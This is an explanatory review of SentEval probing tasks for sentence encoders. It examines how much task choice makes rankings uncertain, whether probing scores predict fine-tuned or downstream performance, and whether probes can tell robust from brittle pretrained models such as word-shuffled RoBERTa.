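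The choice of tasks can add more uncertainty than the choice of test sentences. In the worked ranking, the parsing encoder leads the translation encoder by an average of 0.2 points over ten tasks. The standard error from the test sentences is also about 0.2 points, assuming the errors are independent. But the gap on individual tasks ranges from 13.2 points in favour of the parsing encoder on SentLen to 48.0 points against it on WC. If the ten tasks were a random sample of possible tasks, the standard error of the average gap would be 5.6 points.

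Stekel measured this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing 22 tasks at random from the benchmark's 22, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. In 78.7% of model pairs, the same model led in more than 95% of the draws. Only about 3% of neighbouring pairs in the ranking met that standard, and the order of the top six remained unresolved. The choice of tasks added an error of 0.039 to a model's average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while even the smallest task, with 50 search queries, added only 0.0016.

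Redrawing the same tasks doesn't test how encoders would rank on new ones. Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026), in *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks*, applied 15 ranking schemes to results from MTEB's multilingual benchmark. They also grouped datasets with closely correlated scores and kept one from each group, so that near-duplicates didn't count several times. SentEval's three sets of film review labels would be obvious candidates for such a group. Only NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b was consistently strong across English, French, German, Hindi and Spanish.

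Among the 55 models on both leaderboards, that model ranked 3rd on the multilingual one but 49th on Stekel's Portuguese one. Most of its losses were on search tasks, and Stekel had deliberately excluded translated datasets, on which the model may have an advantage. A model can therefore keep a high rank through many changes to the ranking method and still do poorly on a different collection of tasks.

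### Whether a higher score is better

Averaging task scores makes sense only if a higher score is better on every task, which is reasonable for film reviews but doubtful for sentence length. When Conneau and colleagues tested their translation encoders after each round of training, SentLen accuracy fell while translation quality rose. They suggested that an encoder tends to lose information about length as it learns deeper properties of sentences. That loss would count against the encoder in an average.

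"What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector" presents its probing tasks as a way to explore what different encoders capture, "not to encourage the development of *ad-hoc* models that attain top performance." For that purpose, the autoencoder's scores of 99.1 on SentLen and 17.5 on WC are more useful than its average of 71.1.

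## Whether probing scores predict later performance

An encoder's probing scores would be far more useful if they also predicted how well it does in practical applications. In 2018, Conneau and colleagues looked for such a link by calculating the Spearman correlation between scores on each probing task and each downstream task across more than 40 sentence embeddings.

### Correlations over 40 embeddings

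WC, which tests whether a probe can recover a word from the embedding, correlated positively with every downstream task. SentLen correlated negatively with most of them. Conneau and colleagues concluded that the downstream tasks, at least for the encoders of the time, require little abstract knowledge of language, since an encoder can do well on them largely by preserving the words. This fits the finding that averaged word vectors perform well on tasks such as MR.

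Scores on some structural tasks, namely TopConst and the two number tasks, correlated negatively with scores on several similarity and sentiment datasets. One reason may be that SICK-R was designed to include pairs with the same meaning but different structures, such as an active sentence and its passive version. An encoder that represents structure clearly may place such a pair further apart.

Other results are harder to interpret. SOMO correlated with SICK-E but not with SICK-R, although both use the same sentence pairs. Conneau and colleagues suggested that entailment (SICK-E) requires a deeper analysis of meaning than similarity (SICK-R) does. They did not explain why TREC correlated with more probing tasks than any other downstream task did. It may be because a question's type depends on its question word and structure, which also matter for TopConst.

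More than 40 embeddings sounds like a large sample, but many of them were variants of a few designs. The 2018 paper lists scores for 24 encoders that combine three architectures with seven kinds of training or none. The six trained on autoencoding or parsing have low scores on both WC and MR. New calculations from the published scores show how much the correlations depend on those six:

| | All 24 encoders | Without autoencoding and parsing |
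|---|---|---|
| WC and MR | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| WC and SICK-E | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| SentLen and MR | −0.67 | −0.37 |

With the remaining 18 encoders, a correlation must reach about 0.47 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these three correlations does. WC can therefore identify encoders whose embeddings make the words hard to recover, but it poorly predicts which of the others will do best on film reviews.

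### Predicting the results of fine-tuning

The 2018 comparison kept the encoders frozen on the downstream tasks too, whereas most users of BERT fine-tune it. In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) asked whether probing scores could predict a model's performance after fine-tuning. They estimated that fine-tuning on six tasks takes about 30 hours on a GPU, while probing takes 0.7 hours on a GPU and 1.3 hours on a CPU. If the prediction worked, developers could use probes to pick promising versions of a model during training.

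The study started with five pretrained transformers: RoBERTa, XLM-RoBERTa, ALBERT, DeBERTa and XLNet. To get more models, it trained copies of the first four on scrambled Wikipedia text for between 500 and 6,000 steps, which added 20 corrupted models for a total of 25. It ran seven SentEval probing tasks (all but SentLen, WC and TopConst) on each of the 12 layers, giving 84 scores per model. It also fine-tuned every model on six tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests.

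A linear regression then predicted a model's performance after fine-tuning, A, from three of its probing scores:

A ≈ θ₀ + θ₁s₁ + θ₂s₂ + θ₃s₃.

They measured the error with five-fold cross-validation over the models. As a baseline, they replaced the probing scores with random numbers. For example, if the typical error is 0.05 with random numbers and 0.02 with probing scores, the error reduction is 60%.

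They tried every combination of three probing scores and reported the best one for each GLUE task. They then repeated the search with scores based on a third as many sentences. In the table, the number after each probing task is the layer.

| GLUE task | Error reduction | Best three scores, 1,200 sentences per class | Best three scores, 400 sentences per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (entailment) | 42% | CoordInv 1, TreeDepth 1, BShift 12 | Tense 1, SubjNum 11, CoordInv 12 |
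| CoLA (grammar) | 76% | ObjNum 2, SubjNum 2, TreeDepth 12 | SubjNum 1, BShift 6, TreeDepth 8 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 48% | TreeDepth 1, SOMO 4, ObjNum 7 | BShift 2, ObjNum 7, SOMO 9 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 73% | SubjNum 1, BShift 3, CoordInv 10 | SubjNum 1, Tense 2, CoordInv 6 |
| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 81% | SubjNum 2, Tense 8, CoordInv 9 | SubjNum 1, SubjNum 8, BShift 9 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 77% | TreeDepth 6, Tense 8, Tense 12 | Tense 3, BShift 4, BShift 8 |

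These large reductions could be partly due to luck. There are 95,284 ways to choose three scores out of 84, and with only 25 models to predict, some combination will fit well by chance. A fair baseline would give each model 84 random numbers and report the best three, chosen by the same search. Zhu and colleagues drew their random numbers 100 times to see how much the baseline error varied, but they describe no search for the best draw.

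A rough calculation shows how much this matters. With 25 models, three random features explain on average 3/24, or 12.5%, of the variance in the data used to fit them. If the 95,284 combinations were independent, the best would explain about 70%. Its error would then be

√(0.30 / 0.875) = 0.59

times the typical one, a reduction of about 41% from pure noise. The true figure is probably a little lower, because the combinations overlap. The result for RTE is therefore about what a search through random numbers would produce, and the result for MRPC is not much better. The other four reductions, from 73% to 81%, are too large to explain in this way.

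The study also includes a test without a search, in which the regression used all 12 layers of one probing task. Averaged over the GLUE tasks, the reductions in error ranged from 38% to 43% relative to a regression on 12 random numbers. But this baseline is very weak. It fits 13 weights using only 20 models, so its error should be about 1.7 times that of guessing the average performance. Guessing the average would therefore count as a reduction of about 42%. Some individual results are well above this, such as 79% for SubjNum on CoLA, but the averages are not evidence of any predictive power.

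Even on the four tasks with a real signal, the probing scores may only reflect how badly a model was damaged and which of the five originals it came from. On QQP, for example, RoBERTa and its corrupted copies scored above 90% while most other models scored around 80%, so a regression that only separated RoBERTa models from the rest would do well. This would also explain why only two of the 18 selected scores stayed the same when the number of probing sentences changed. If most probing scores fall as damage increases, many different combinations of them will predict performance about equally well.

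Zhu and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that probing scores merely revealed which original model a copy came from. They trained classifiers to identify the original from three probing scores. The best combination was right for 8% of the models, compared with 24% for always answering "RoBERTa", which they took as a sign that the corrupted copies were sufficiently distinct. But 8% is suspiciously low for the best of so many attempts, since random guessing among five answers should often do better. This could have happened if the models were sorted by origin when the researchers split them into fifths. Nearly all the copies of one model would then be in the same test group, and the classifier would have had almost no examples of the right answer to learn from.

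A much stronger test would leave out one original model and all its copies, fit the regression to the others, and predict the results for the missing group. A useful baseline would predict from only the name of the original model and the number of training steps on scrambled text. Without these tests, the study is good evidence that probes can detect damage that also harms fine-tuning, but not that they can predict which of two undamaged models will do better.

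### Tasks with several sentences

In *Less Mature is More Adaptable for Sentence-level Language Modeling*, Sancheti, Dale and colleagues (2025) tested whether probing scores predict performance on tasks that SentEval lacks. A frozen encoder turned each sentence of a passage into a vector, and a transformer trained from scratch processed the sequence of vectors. In the sentence-ordering task, the transformer predicted each shuffled sentence's original position as a fraction, such as 0.6 for the third of five. The other tasks were to label the role of each sentence in a computer science abstract and to decide whether a paragraph entails a statement.

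They calculated Spearman correlations between these results and average scores on three suites: SentEval's probing tasks, DiscoEval (which tests for relations between sentences) and MTEB.

| | Ordering, general | Entailment, general | Ordering, scientific | Sentence roles, scientific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentEval probing | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| DiscoEval | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
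| MTEB | 0.17 | 0.22 | −0.53 | −0.17 |

Sancheti and colleagues concluded that syntactic and discourse properties drive performance on such tasks, while MTEB scores do not. SentEval seems to predict performance better than MTEB on scientific text, but on the two general tasks its correlations with performance are close to zero and slightly below MTEB's.

The main problem is the small number of encoders. The study's charts show seven, all built on BERT or on SciBERT, a version pretrained on scientific papers. With seven independent points, a Spearman correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the twelve correlations does. A single encoder can also change the result a great deal. Sentence-BERT is one of the specialized encoders that do well on MTEB, but it had the lowest accuracy on the scientific tasks, perhaps because its training data was mostly general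 text, and this alone lowers the MTEB correlations.

SentEval predicted performance better in a second comparison, which kept the encoder the same and changed only the pooling rule and the layer. For BERT, SciBERT and a SimCSE version of BERT, its twelve correlations with the four tasks were all positive, between 0.40 and 0.90. Each correlation is based on only about seven variants. One of these, the first token's vector after an extra output layer, did worse in both kinds of test than the same vector before that layer. Still, the consistently positive correlations suggest that probing scores are more useful for choosing how to take a vector from a given model than for choosing between models.

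### Information that a model does not use

A high probing score might fail to predict performance because the model doesn't use the information the probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with the SentEval tasks Tense, SubjNum and ObjNum. Like Conneau and colleagues, they trained encoders on entailment pairs, but they trained one group only on pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense. Tense can't help an encoder classify these pairs as entailment, contradiction or neither, because it is the same in all of them. The researchers made a similar set with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects, and trained a comparison group on the same number of ordinary pairs.

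The probes worked almost equally well on both groups. These are the results for a BiLSTM that averages its states:

| Probing task | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained on pairs with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| SubjNum | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| ObjNum | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The largest drop across the four encoder designs was 2.6 points. The control was imperfect, because the rule for selecting past-tense pairs agreed with SentEval's labels only 89% of the time, so the selected pairs probably included some other tenses. But the drop would probably have been much larger if the encoders had preserved tense mainly because it helped with entailment.

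Most of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors. After ordinary entailment training, the same BiLSTM scored 82.5 on Tense with pretrained vectors and 61.4 with vectors trained from scratch. Holding tense constant still made little difference without pretrained vectors. The scores on the smaller training sets were 63.8 and 63.1, both above the 50% expected from guessing.

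Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which only the first letter mattered. One string of letters "entailed" another if both began with *a* or both began with *b*. They then inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the *c* well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. When they made the encoder smaller, the probe's accuracy fell while accuracy on the task stayed about the same. An encoder with spare capacity can evidently retain information that the task doesn't require.

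These experiments are a serious objection to using SentEval to explain how an encoder solves the task it was trained on. They matter less to someone who wants to reuse a frozen encoder, because a new classifier trained on its embeddings can use any information they contain. Ravichander and colleagues make the same distinction. But the new classifier still has to extract that information, and it may have only SICK-E's 4,500 training pairs to learn from, while the probe had 100,000 sentences.

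### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use more directly. They removed a property from BERT's word vectors and checked whether BERT became worse at predicting words. The removal starts with a linear probe, whose weights w point in the direction that best reveals the property. One then subtracts the part of each vector h that lies in that direction:

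h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w.

With w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), w·h is 2 and w·w is 1, so h′ = (0.8, −0.6). Now w·h′ is 0 for every vector, so the probe can't tell them apart. A new probe may find the property in another direction, so the procedure repeats until a probe does no better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions.

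BERT's vectors have 768 entries. The last three columns of the table give its accuracy at predicting words when the words themselves were visible in the input:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Directions removed | Before removal | After random removal | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
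| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Probes easily find where phrases start and end in BERT's final layer, but removing this information there slightly improved word prediction, so it is clearly present in that layer without being needed there. BERT may still use it in earlier layers. In a version of the experiment that hid the word to be predicted, removing phrase boundaries did the most harm in the middle layers (5 to 7).

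The result for parts of speech is strong evidence that the model uses them, since removing information about the 12 classes lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by only about 4. The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker. The procedure removed 738 of 768 directions, which is almost the entire representation, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. When the word was hidden, accuracy fell to 4.7% with either kind of removal.

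Part of the trouble is that the repeated probes used for removal also remove information unrelated to the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes two replacements for this method. Mean projection removes one direction per class, calculated from that class's average vector, so grammatical relations would take 41 directions instead of 738. LEACE has been proven to remove everything a linear probe could use.

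Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.085) between a probe's accuracy and the damage from removing the property. Six points are too few to rule out even a fairly strong correlation, so the result for phrase boundaries is better evidence for their conclusion. They also cite a 2020 study by Tamkin and colleagues in which probing scores did not correlate with performance after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues later reported that the two did correlate in their partly damaged models.

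### Probing against prompting

People use large language models mostly by giving them written instructions, so researchers can also compare a probe's results with the model's own answers. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for two kinds of analogy in *When Models Know More Than They Say*. In the rhetorical task, the model gets a phrase from one of Augustine's Latin sermons and must find the phrases that parallel it, as "health might be wounded" parallels "life might die". In the narrative task, it must find stories that illustrate the same proverb.

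The program ranks a list of candidates, and the score is mean average precision. If the two correct candidates rank first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at rank one and 2/4 at rank four, for an average of 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1.

| | Rhetorical | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on a small Llama 3 model | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| The same model family, prompted | 0.17 to 0.18 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.90 | 0.82 |
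| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 0.91 | 0.82 |

The gap on the rhetorical task may simply reflect the distance between phrases. Parallel phrases usually stand close together in a sermon, and a baseline from McGovern and colleagues that ranks by distance alone, without a language model, scores 0.98. Adding the embeddings raised the score by only 0.0002. McGovern and colleagues instead attribute the gap to a difference between what the Llama models encode and what they can do.

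The embeddings probably also encode distance, because the researchers ran each whole sermon through the model before extracting the vectors for single phrases. But the prompted models got 20 candidates in random order so that position would not help them. The probe may therefore have succeeded by using a clue that the prompted models didn't have. On the narrative task, where the candidates are separate stories and distance plays no part, the gap disappears.

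Probes often pick up such clues. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes that rated the proficiency of language learners beat a baseline by 0.141 on the collections they were trained on but by only 0.043 on others, apparently because they relied on language and topic. A fairer comparison on the sermons would use wrong candidates that are as close to the original phrase as the right ones, and would give the probe and the prompted model the same lists.

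## Whether the tasks separate robust from brittle training

Researchers can train the same model twice on the same data, get the same test accuracy both times, and still find that only one of the two models does well on an out-of-distribution test, whose examples differ systematically from the training examples. Training is called robust if performance holds up on such a test and brittle if it collapses. Good out-of-distribution tests take a lot of work to build, so it would be useful if SentEval's existing tasks could be used to predict which encoders are brittle.

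### One hundred nearly identical models

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large collection of labeled entailment pairs. Only the random seed differed between runs, which changed the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On ordinary held-out pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average.

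McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test built to catch three shortcuts. The most important here is lexical overlap, the assumption that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words. The other two are the assumptions that a sentence entails any unbroken stretch of its words and any complete phrase within it. For each shortcut, HANS contains sentence pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer and pairs where it gives the wrong one.

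When lexical overlap gave the right answer, the models scored between 93% and 98%. When it gave the wrong answer, they scored between 5% and 55%, with guessing at 50%. These pairs come in five kinds, and in each of them the second sentence does not follow from the first:

| Kind of pair | Example | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist. / The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
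| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. / The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. / The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. / The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. / The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

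The best model was robust only relative to the others, since it rejected just 55% of the false inferences overall. Every model failed on passives. But on the prepositional phrases, models ranged from almost always using the shortcut to usually avoiding it, depending on the seed.

### Other seeds and newer models

McCoy and colleagues suspected that the models would vary even more if pretraining were repeated too. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained BERT 25 times with different seeds. Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy agreed on about 88% of the HANS pairs where the shortcuts fail, compared with about 82% for two models from different copies.

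They also proposed the Multi-Bootstrap, a way to measure the uncertainty. It resembles Stekel's repeated redrawing of tasks, but it redraws both the pretraining seeds and the test examples, and averages the accuracy each time. The spread of the averages reflects both the choice of seeds and the choice of examples. Most papers that report SentEval scores for BERT use the one copy that Google released, so their error bars can reflect only the choice of examples. That copy also isn't entirely typical. It beat all 25 new copies at detecting duplicate questions and did worse than they did at answering questions about a text, although small differences in the training setup may be partly responsible.

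Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did the same for language models that generate text. They trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Their probes for seven properties, including parts of speech and sentiment, gave similar results across seeds. The models' answers to multiple-choice questions were less similar, with a Cohen's kappa between seeds of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers could identify two abnormal runs of the largest model from their accuracy and from sudden jumps in the training loss.

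Models with similar probing scores can therefore give rather different answers. But the study used none of SentEval's probing tasks and no out-of-distribution test like HANS, so it doesn't settle whether probes can identify a brittle model.

### The missing experiment

The obvious experiment is to run the ten probing tasks on McCoy and colleagues' 100 models, whose weights are public, and correlate the scores on each task with HANS scores. Nobody appears to have published this. It would be a much better test than the correlations over seven encoders or 25 partly damaged models, because with 100 models a correlation of only 0.2 is significant at the 5% level.

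Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, came closest. They studied measures of how much two models' internal vectors differ. For the 100 BERTs, they took the model most accurate on the overlap pairs as a reference and measured every other model's distance from it, using only ordinary MNLI sentences. Models further from the reference tended to do worse on HANS. For the three main measures, the rank correlation averaged between 0.46 and 0.57 over the 12 layers.

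This is good evidence that robust and brittle models process even ordinary sentences differently. However, researchers can't yet use this difference to identify brittle models in advance, because they need the HANS scores to choose the reference.

In that study, Ding and colleagues probed ten differently pretrained BERTs for film review sentiment and for whether a text answers a question, rather than using SentEval's ten probing tasks. Accuracy depended strongly on the layer and only weakly on the seed. They also wrote that models with similar probing accuracy "often have highly variable OOD [out-of-distribution] accuracy". That may well be true, but for language they report probing results for one set of models and out-of-distribution results for others.

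The distance measures did much worse on 100 smaller BERTs that differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. The best correlations were 0.24 with a test on antonyms and 0.12 with one on numbers. A newer measure in *From Layers to Networks* (2026) reaches correlations of 0.41 and 0.20, clearly better but still weak.

The missing experiment should include probes of the upper layers. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) took the ten best and ten worst of the 100 BERTs on the overlap pairs and joined the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. On ordinary MNLI pairs, the joined models worked almost as well as the originals when the join was low down. When the join was in roughly the last quarter of the layers, accuracy fell sharply if one part came from a good model and the other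 from a bad one, but hardly at all if both came from the same group.

There are two reasons to doubt that SentEval would detect the difference. First, the ten tasks barely measure what HANS tests. "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor" have the same length, words, tree shape and tense. Both have a singular subject and a singular object, and nobody has altered either sentence, so every probing task that applies to them has the same correct answer for both. SubjNum and ObjNum are the best candidates, since swapping the nouns changes their answers when one noun is plural, as with the senators and the artist. But averaged word vectors score about 80 on these two tasks without representing who did what.

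Second, BERT processes the two sentences of an entailment pair together and can use lexical overlap as a shortcut for comparing them. SentEval's probing tasks supply one sentence at a time, so a model that represents each sentence well but compares them badly might still score well.

### RoBERTa trained on shuffled sentences

Without that experiment, the best evidence comes from models with a known defect. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pretrained RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words within each sentence. In the most severe version, no word stayed in its original position. In three milder versions, they kept random stretches of two, three or four words together while shuffling. For a further baseline, they drew words at random according to their frequency, so words from the same sentence no longer appeared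 together. They trained each version with three seeds.

The damage was hard to see once the models were fine-tuned on normal sentences. The model trained on fully shuffled text was on average only 3.3 points less accurate than the one trained on natural text. Even on PAWS, whose near-identical sentence pairs are designed to require word order, it scored 89.7, compared with 94.5 for the natural-text model. The model trained on random text was 18 points behind on average, so which words occur together in a sentence matters a good deal.

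Sinha and colleagues then froze the models and ran all ten probing tasks on the final layer. The last two rows are new calculations from their scores.

| Task | Natural order | Four-word units shuffled | Three-word units | Two-word units | Single words shuffled | Random text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen | 78.9 | 92.9 | 91.5 | 93.5 | 88.3 | 86.7 |
| WC | 31.8 | 57.8 | 48.8 | 62.5 | 64.0 | 36.6 |
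| TreeDepth | 36.0 | 40.1 | 38.6 | 41.4 | 40.2 | 32.5 |
| TopConst | 78.3 | 72.5 | 70.3 | 74.3 | 70.9 | 61.5 |
| BShift | 81.8 | 76.1 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 58.4 | 57.4 |
| Tense | 87.8 | 88.3 | 86.7 | 87.9 | 87.9 | 68.5 |
| SubjNum | 85.1 | 85.7 | 83.8 | 84.9 | 83.5 | 71.3 |
| ObjNum | 75.9 | 83.0 | 81.0 | 84.0 | 83.4 | 66.6 |
| SOMO | 58.4 | 58.9 | 57.0 | 57.6 | 56.5 | 50.1 |
| CoordInv | 70.9 | 61.3 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 57.0 | 56.3 |
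| Mean of ten | 68.5 | 71.6 | 69.5 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 58.7 |
| Mean without SentLen and WC | 71.8 | 70.7 | 69.4 | 70.6 | 67.2 | 58.0 |

The natural-order model has a worse ten-task mean than all four shuffled models, so a researcher who used that mean to choose a model would pick a defective one.

BShift and CoordInv, by contrast, do separate the models. The natural-order model leads the fully shuffled one by 23.4 points on BShift and 13.9 on CoordInv. It also leads the best shuffled model by 4.5 and 9.6 points, well beyond the variation between seeds. Its 4.0-point lead over the best shuffled model on TopConst is less secure, because the standard deviation across its own three seeds is 4.1.

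The natural-order model has the highest average only when the two surface tasks, SentLen and WC, are left out. Its low scores on those tasks may be due more to the layer tested than to the training, since BERT's scores on both also drop towards the top layer. Comparing each model's best layer instead of its last might well have put the natural-order model ahead on all ten tasks.

### Tests without a trained probe

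Sinha and colleagues also tested the models without training a classifier, so the results depended only on what the models had learned in pretraining. They hid a verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table", and compared the probabilities the model gave to "are" and "is". The model was right if the correct form got the higher probability.

They used three collections of sentences from earlier researchers and balanced two of them so that singular and plural answers were equally common:

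| Sentences | Natural order | Best shuffled model | Worst shuffled model | Random text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Wikipedia (Linzen and colleagues, 2016) | 91.2 | 66.9 | 59.0 | 65.4 |
| Constructed pairs (Marvin and Linzen, 2018) | 88.1 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 50.1 |
| With random substitute words (Gulordava and colleagues, 2018) | 68.7 | 69.5 | 60.2 | 60.9 |

On the Wikipedia sentences, the natural-order model leads by at least 24 points. On SubjNum, which also tests grammatical number, it scores 85.1 and the shuffled models score between 83.5 and 85.7. A SubjNum probe can get most of its accuracy by detecting plural words anywhere in the sentence. The agreement test is much harder to pass without connecting the verb to its subject.

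The third collection shows no such gap, and the natural-order model's scores on it have a standard deviation of 11.6 points across three seeds. So a test without a trained probe doesn't necessarily separate good models from bad ones. The comparison is also a little unfair to the shuffled models, which had never been given an ordinary sentence before the test, so some of their errors may come from the unfamiliar input.

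A trained probe can even separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than a language model's own sentence probabilities. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made a damaged copy of each by inserting, deleting or locally shuffling words. They trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies. This task is much like BShift, but with more kinds of damage. They then tested the probe on grammar benchmarks it hadn't been trained on, and it did better than the sentence probabilities on all three English benchmarks.

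The English probe also worked in other languages. With Google's Gemma 2 9B, it scored 0.83 on Swedish and probability scored 0.66, where chance is 0.5. The probe's advantage was smaller or absent for some closely matched pairs. On Dutch pairs, probability scored 0.86 and the probe 0.84. Agreement tests like the ones above use closely matched pairs, so both results can be right. The study is encouraging for SentEval because it suggests that the ability to spot scrambled words goes with more general information about grammar.

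### Had the shuffled models lost word order?

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found that the same models had kept a good deal of information about word order. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict which of two words came first in an ordinary sentence, using the words' final-layer vectors. With 10,000 training examples, accuracy was 80.4% for the natural-order model and 71.8% for the fully shuffled one. It was 50.2% for a RoBERTa trained on natural text without position embeddings, the vectors that mark each token's place in the sentence.

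Part of the explanation is that Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words before RoBERTa's tokenizer split the rare ones into pieces. If the tokenizer splits "werewolf" into "were" and "wolf", the two pieces stay together and in order wherever the word ends up, so the model could still learn that neighbouring positions matter. Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance. Even shuffling after the split left some information about word order, probably because some words, such as "thank", are especially common in short sentences.

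Ravishankar and colleagues also said that it does not appear to matter whether a model learned its position embeddings from natural or shuffled text. This goes too far, because their own table shows the natural-order model ahead by between 9 and 17 points, depending on the amount of training data.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A model can track each word's position, which is enough to tell which of two words comes first, without having learned which word orders are normal. BShift requires knowing which orders are normal, and the fully shuffled model scores 58.4 on that task.

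This gap also affects later use, at least on some tasks. On six tasks that depend more on context than most of GLUE does, Ravishankar and colleagues found an average loss of 8.1 points from shuffling. One is WinoGrande, where a model must decide whom a pronoun refers to, as in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". The natural-order model scored 62.9 and the fully shuffled one 55.7. Guessing gives 50, so shuffling removed more than half of the model's margin over chance. But *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) tested the models on word analogies and found only slight differences, in either direction.

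### Pretraining without linguistic content

In *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, Alajrami and Aletras (2022) left the text intact and changed what the model had to predict. Two of their five objectives were linguistic. One was BERT's usual task of predicting hidden words, and the other was detecting words that had been moved or replaced.

The other three were meant to teach nothing about language. In one, the model predicts only the first letter of the hidden word. In another, it predicts the remainder when the sum of the word's character codes is divided by five. For "cat" the codes are 99, 97 and 116, which add up to 312, so the answer is 2. In the last, the labels are random.

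They probed the first token's vector at every layer with nine of the ten tasks, leaving out WC, and reported the best layer. They also fine-tuned every model on GLUE. For the largest model, with the means newly calculated, the results were:

| Objective | Mean of nine probing tasks | BShift | SOMO | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden words | 76.4 | 86.5 | 61.7 | 79.8 |
| Moved or replaced words | 78.1 | 91.3 | 59.6 | 79.8 |
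| First letter | 76.4 | 85.0 | 56.5 | 76.7 |
| Character codes | 76.1 | 82.7 | 54.0 | 75.2 |
| Random labels | 67.3 | 68.9 | 50.4 | 56.4 |

Alajrami and Aletras concluded that the pretraining objective may have little effect on what a model learns about language. The probing means support this for the first four objectives. But the character-code model is 4.6 points behind the hidden-word model on GLUE and only 0.3 behind on the probing mean, so the probing mean doesn't show a difference that matters when the models are used.

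SOMO scores fall in the same order as the GLUE averages, apart from the tie at the top. The order also matches exactly for the medium-sized model, and in the smallest one only two objectives with nearly equal GLUE averages swap places. But with nine tasks to choose from, one of them is quite likely to fit well by luck, so it would take a fresh set of objectives to test whether SOMO can serve as a quick check on a new training method.

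Training on random labels severely hurt only the largest model. The medium-sized one still scored 72.2 on the probing mean, against 74.1 when trained on hidden words, and 69.3 on GLUE, against 76.4. The large run may have gone wrong. Alajrami and Aletras describe repeating the fine-tuning and the probing, but not the pretraining, so we can't tell whether another pretraining seed would have given the same collapse.

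### One task or the average

There is a decent case for considering each task's score separately. BShift and CoordInv scores revealed the effects of shuffled pretraining even though the mean favored the shuffled model, and WinoGrande results later confirmed the defect. BShift scores also made it easy to detect the damage in the BERT that Zhu and colleagues had trained on scrambled text. A developer who worries about word order can look at only these two tasks.

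The case against using the tasks this way is that one has to know which task to look at. In Sinha and colleagues' results, the largest gap is on WC, where the natural-order model scores 32 points below the fully shuffled one. Someone who relied on WC to detect brittle training would have wrongly rejected the natural-order model. Checking every task doesn't solve this, because with ten independent tasks and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, about 40% of comparisons between equally good models would produce at least one false alarm.

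The defects in these studies were also very large. Shuffling a training corpus is a deliberate change, whereas the 100 BERTs differed only in their seeds. A single task is a sensible way to check a specific suspicion about an encoder, but the shuffled models provide little evidence about whether one can be used to identify an unlucky seed.

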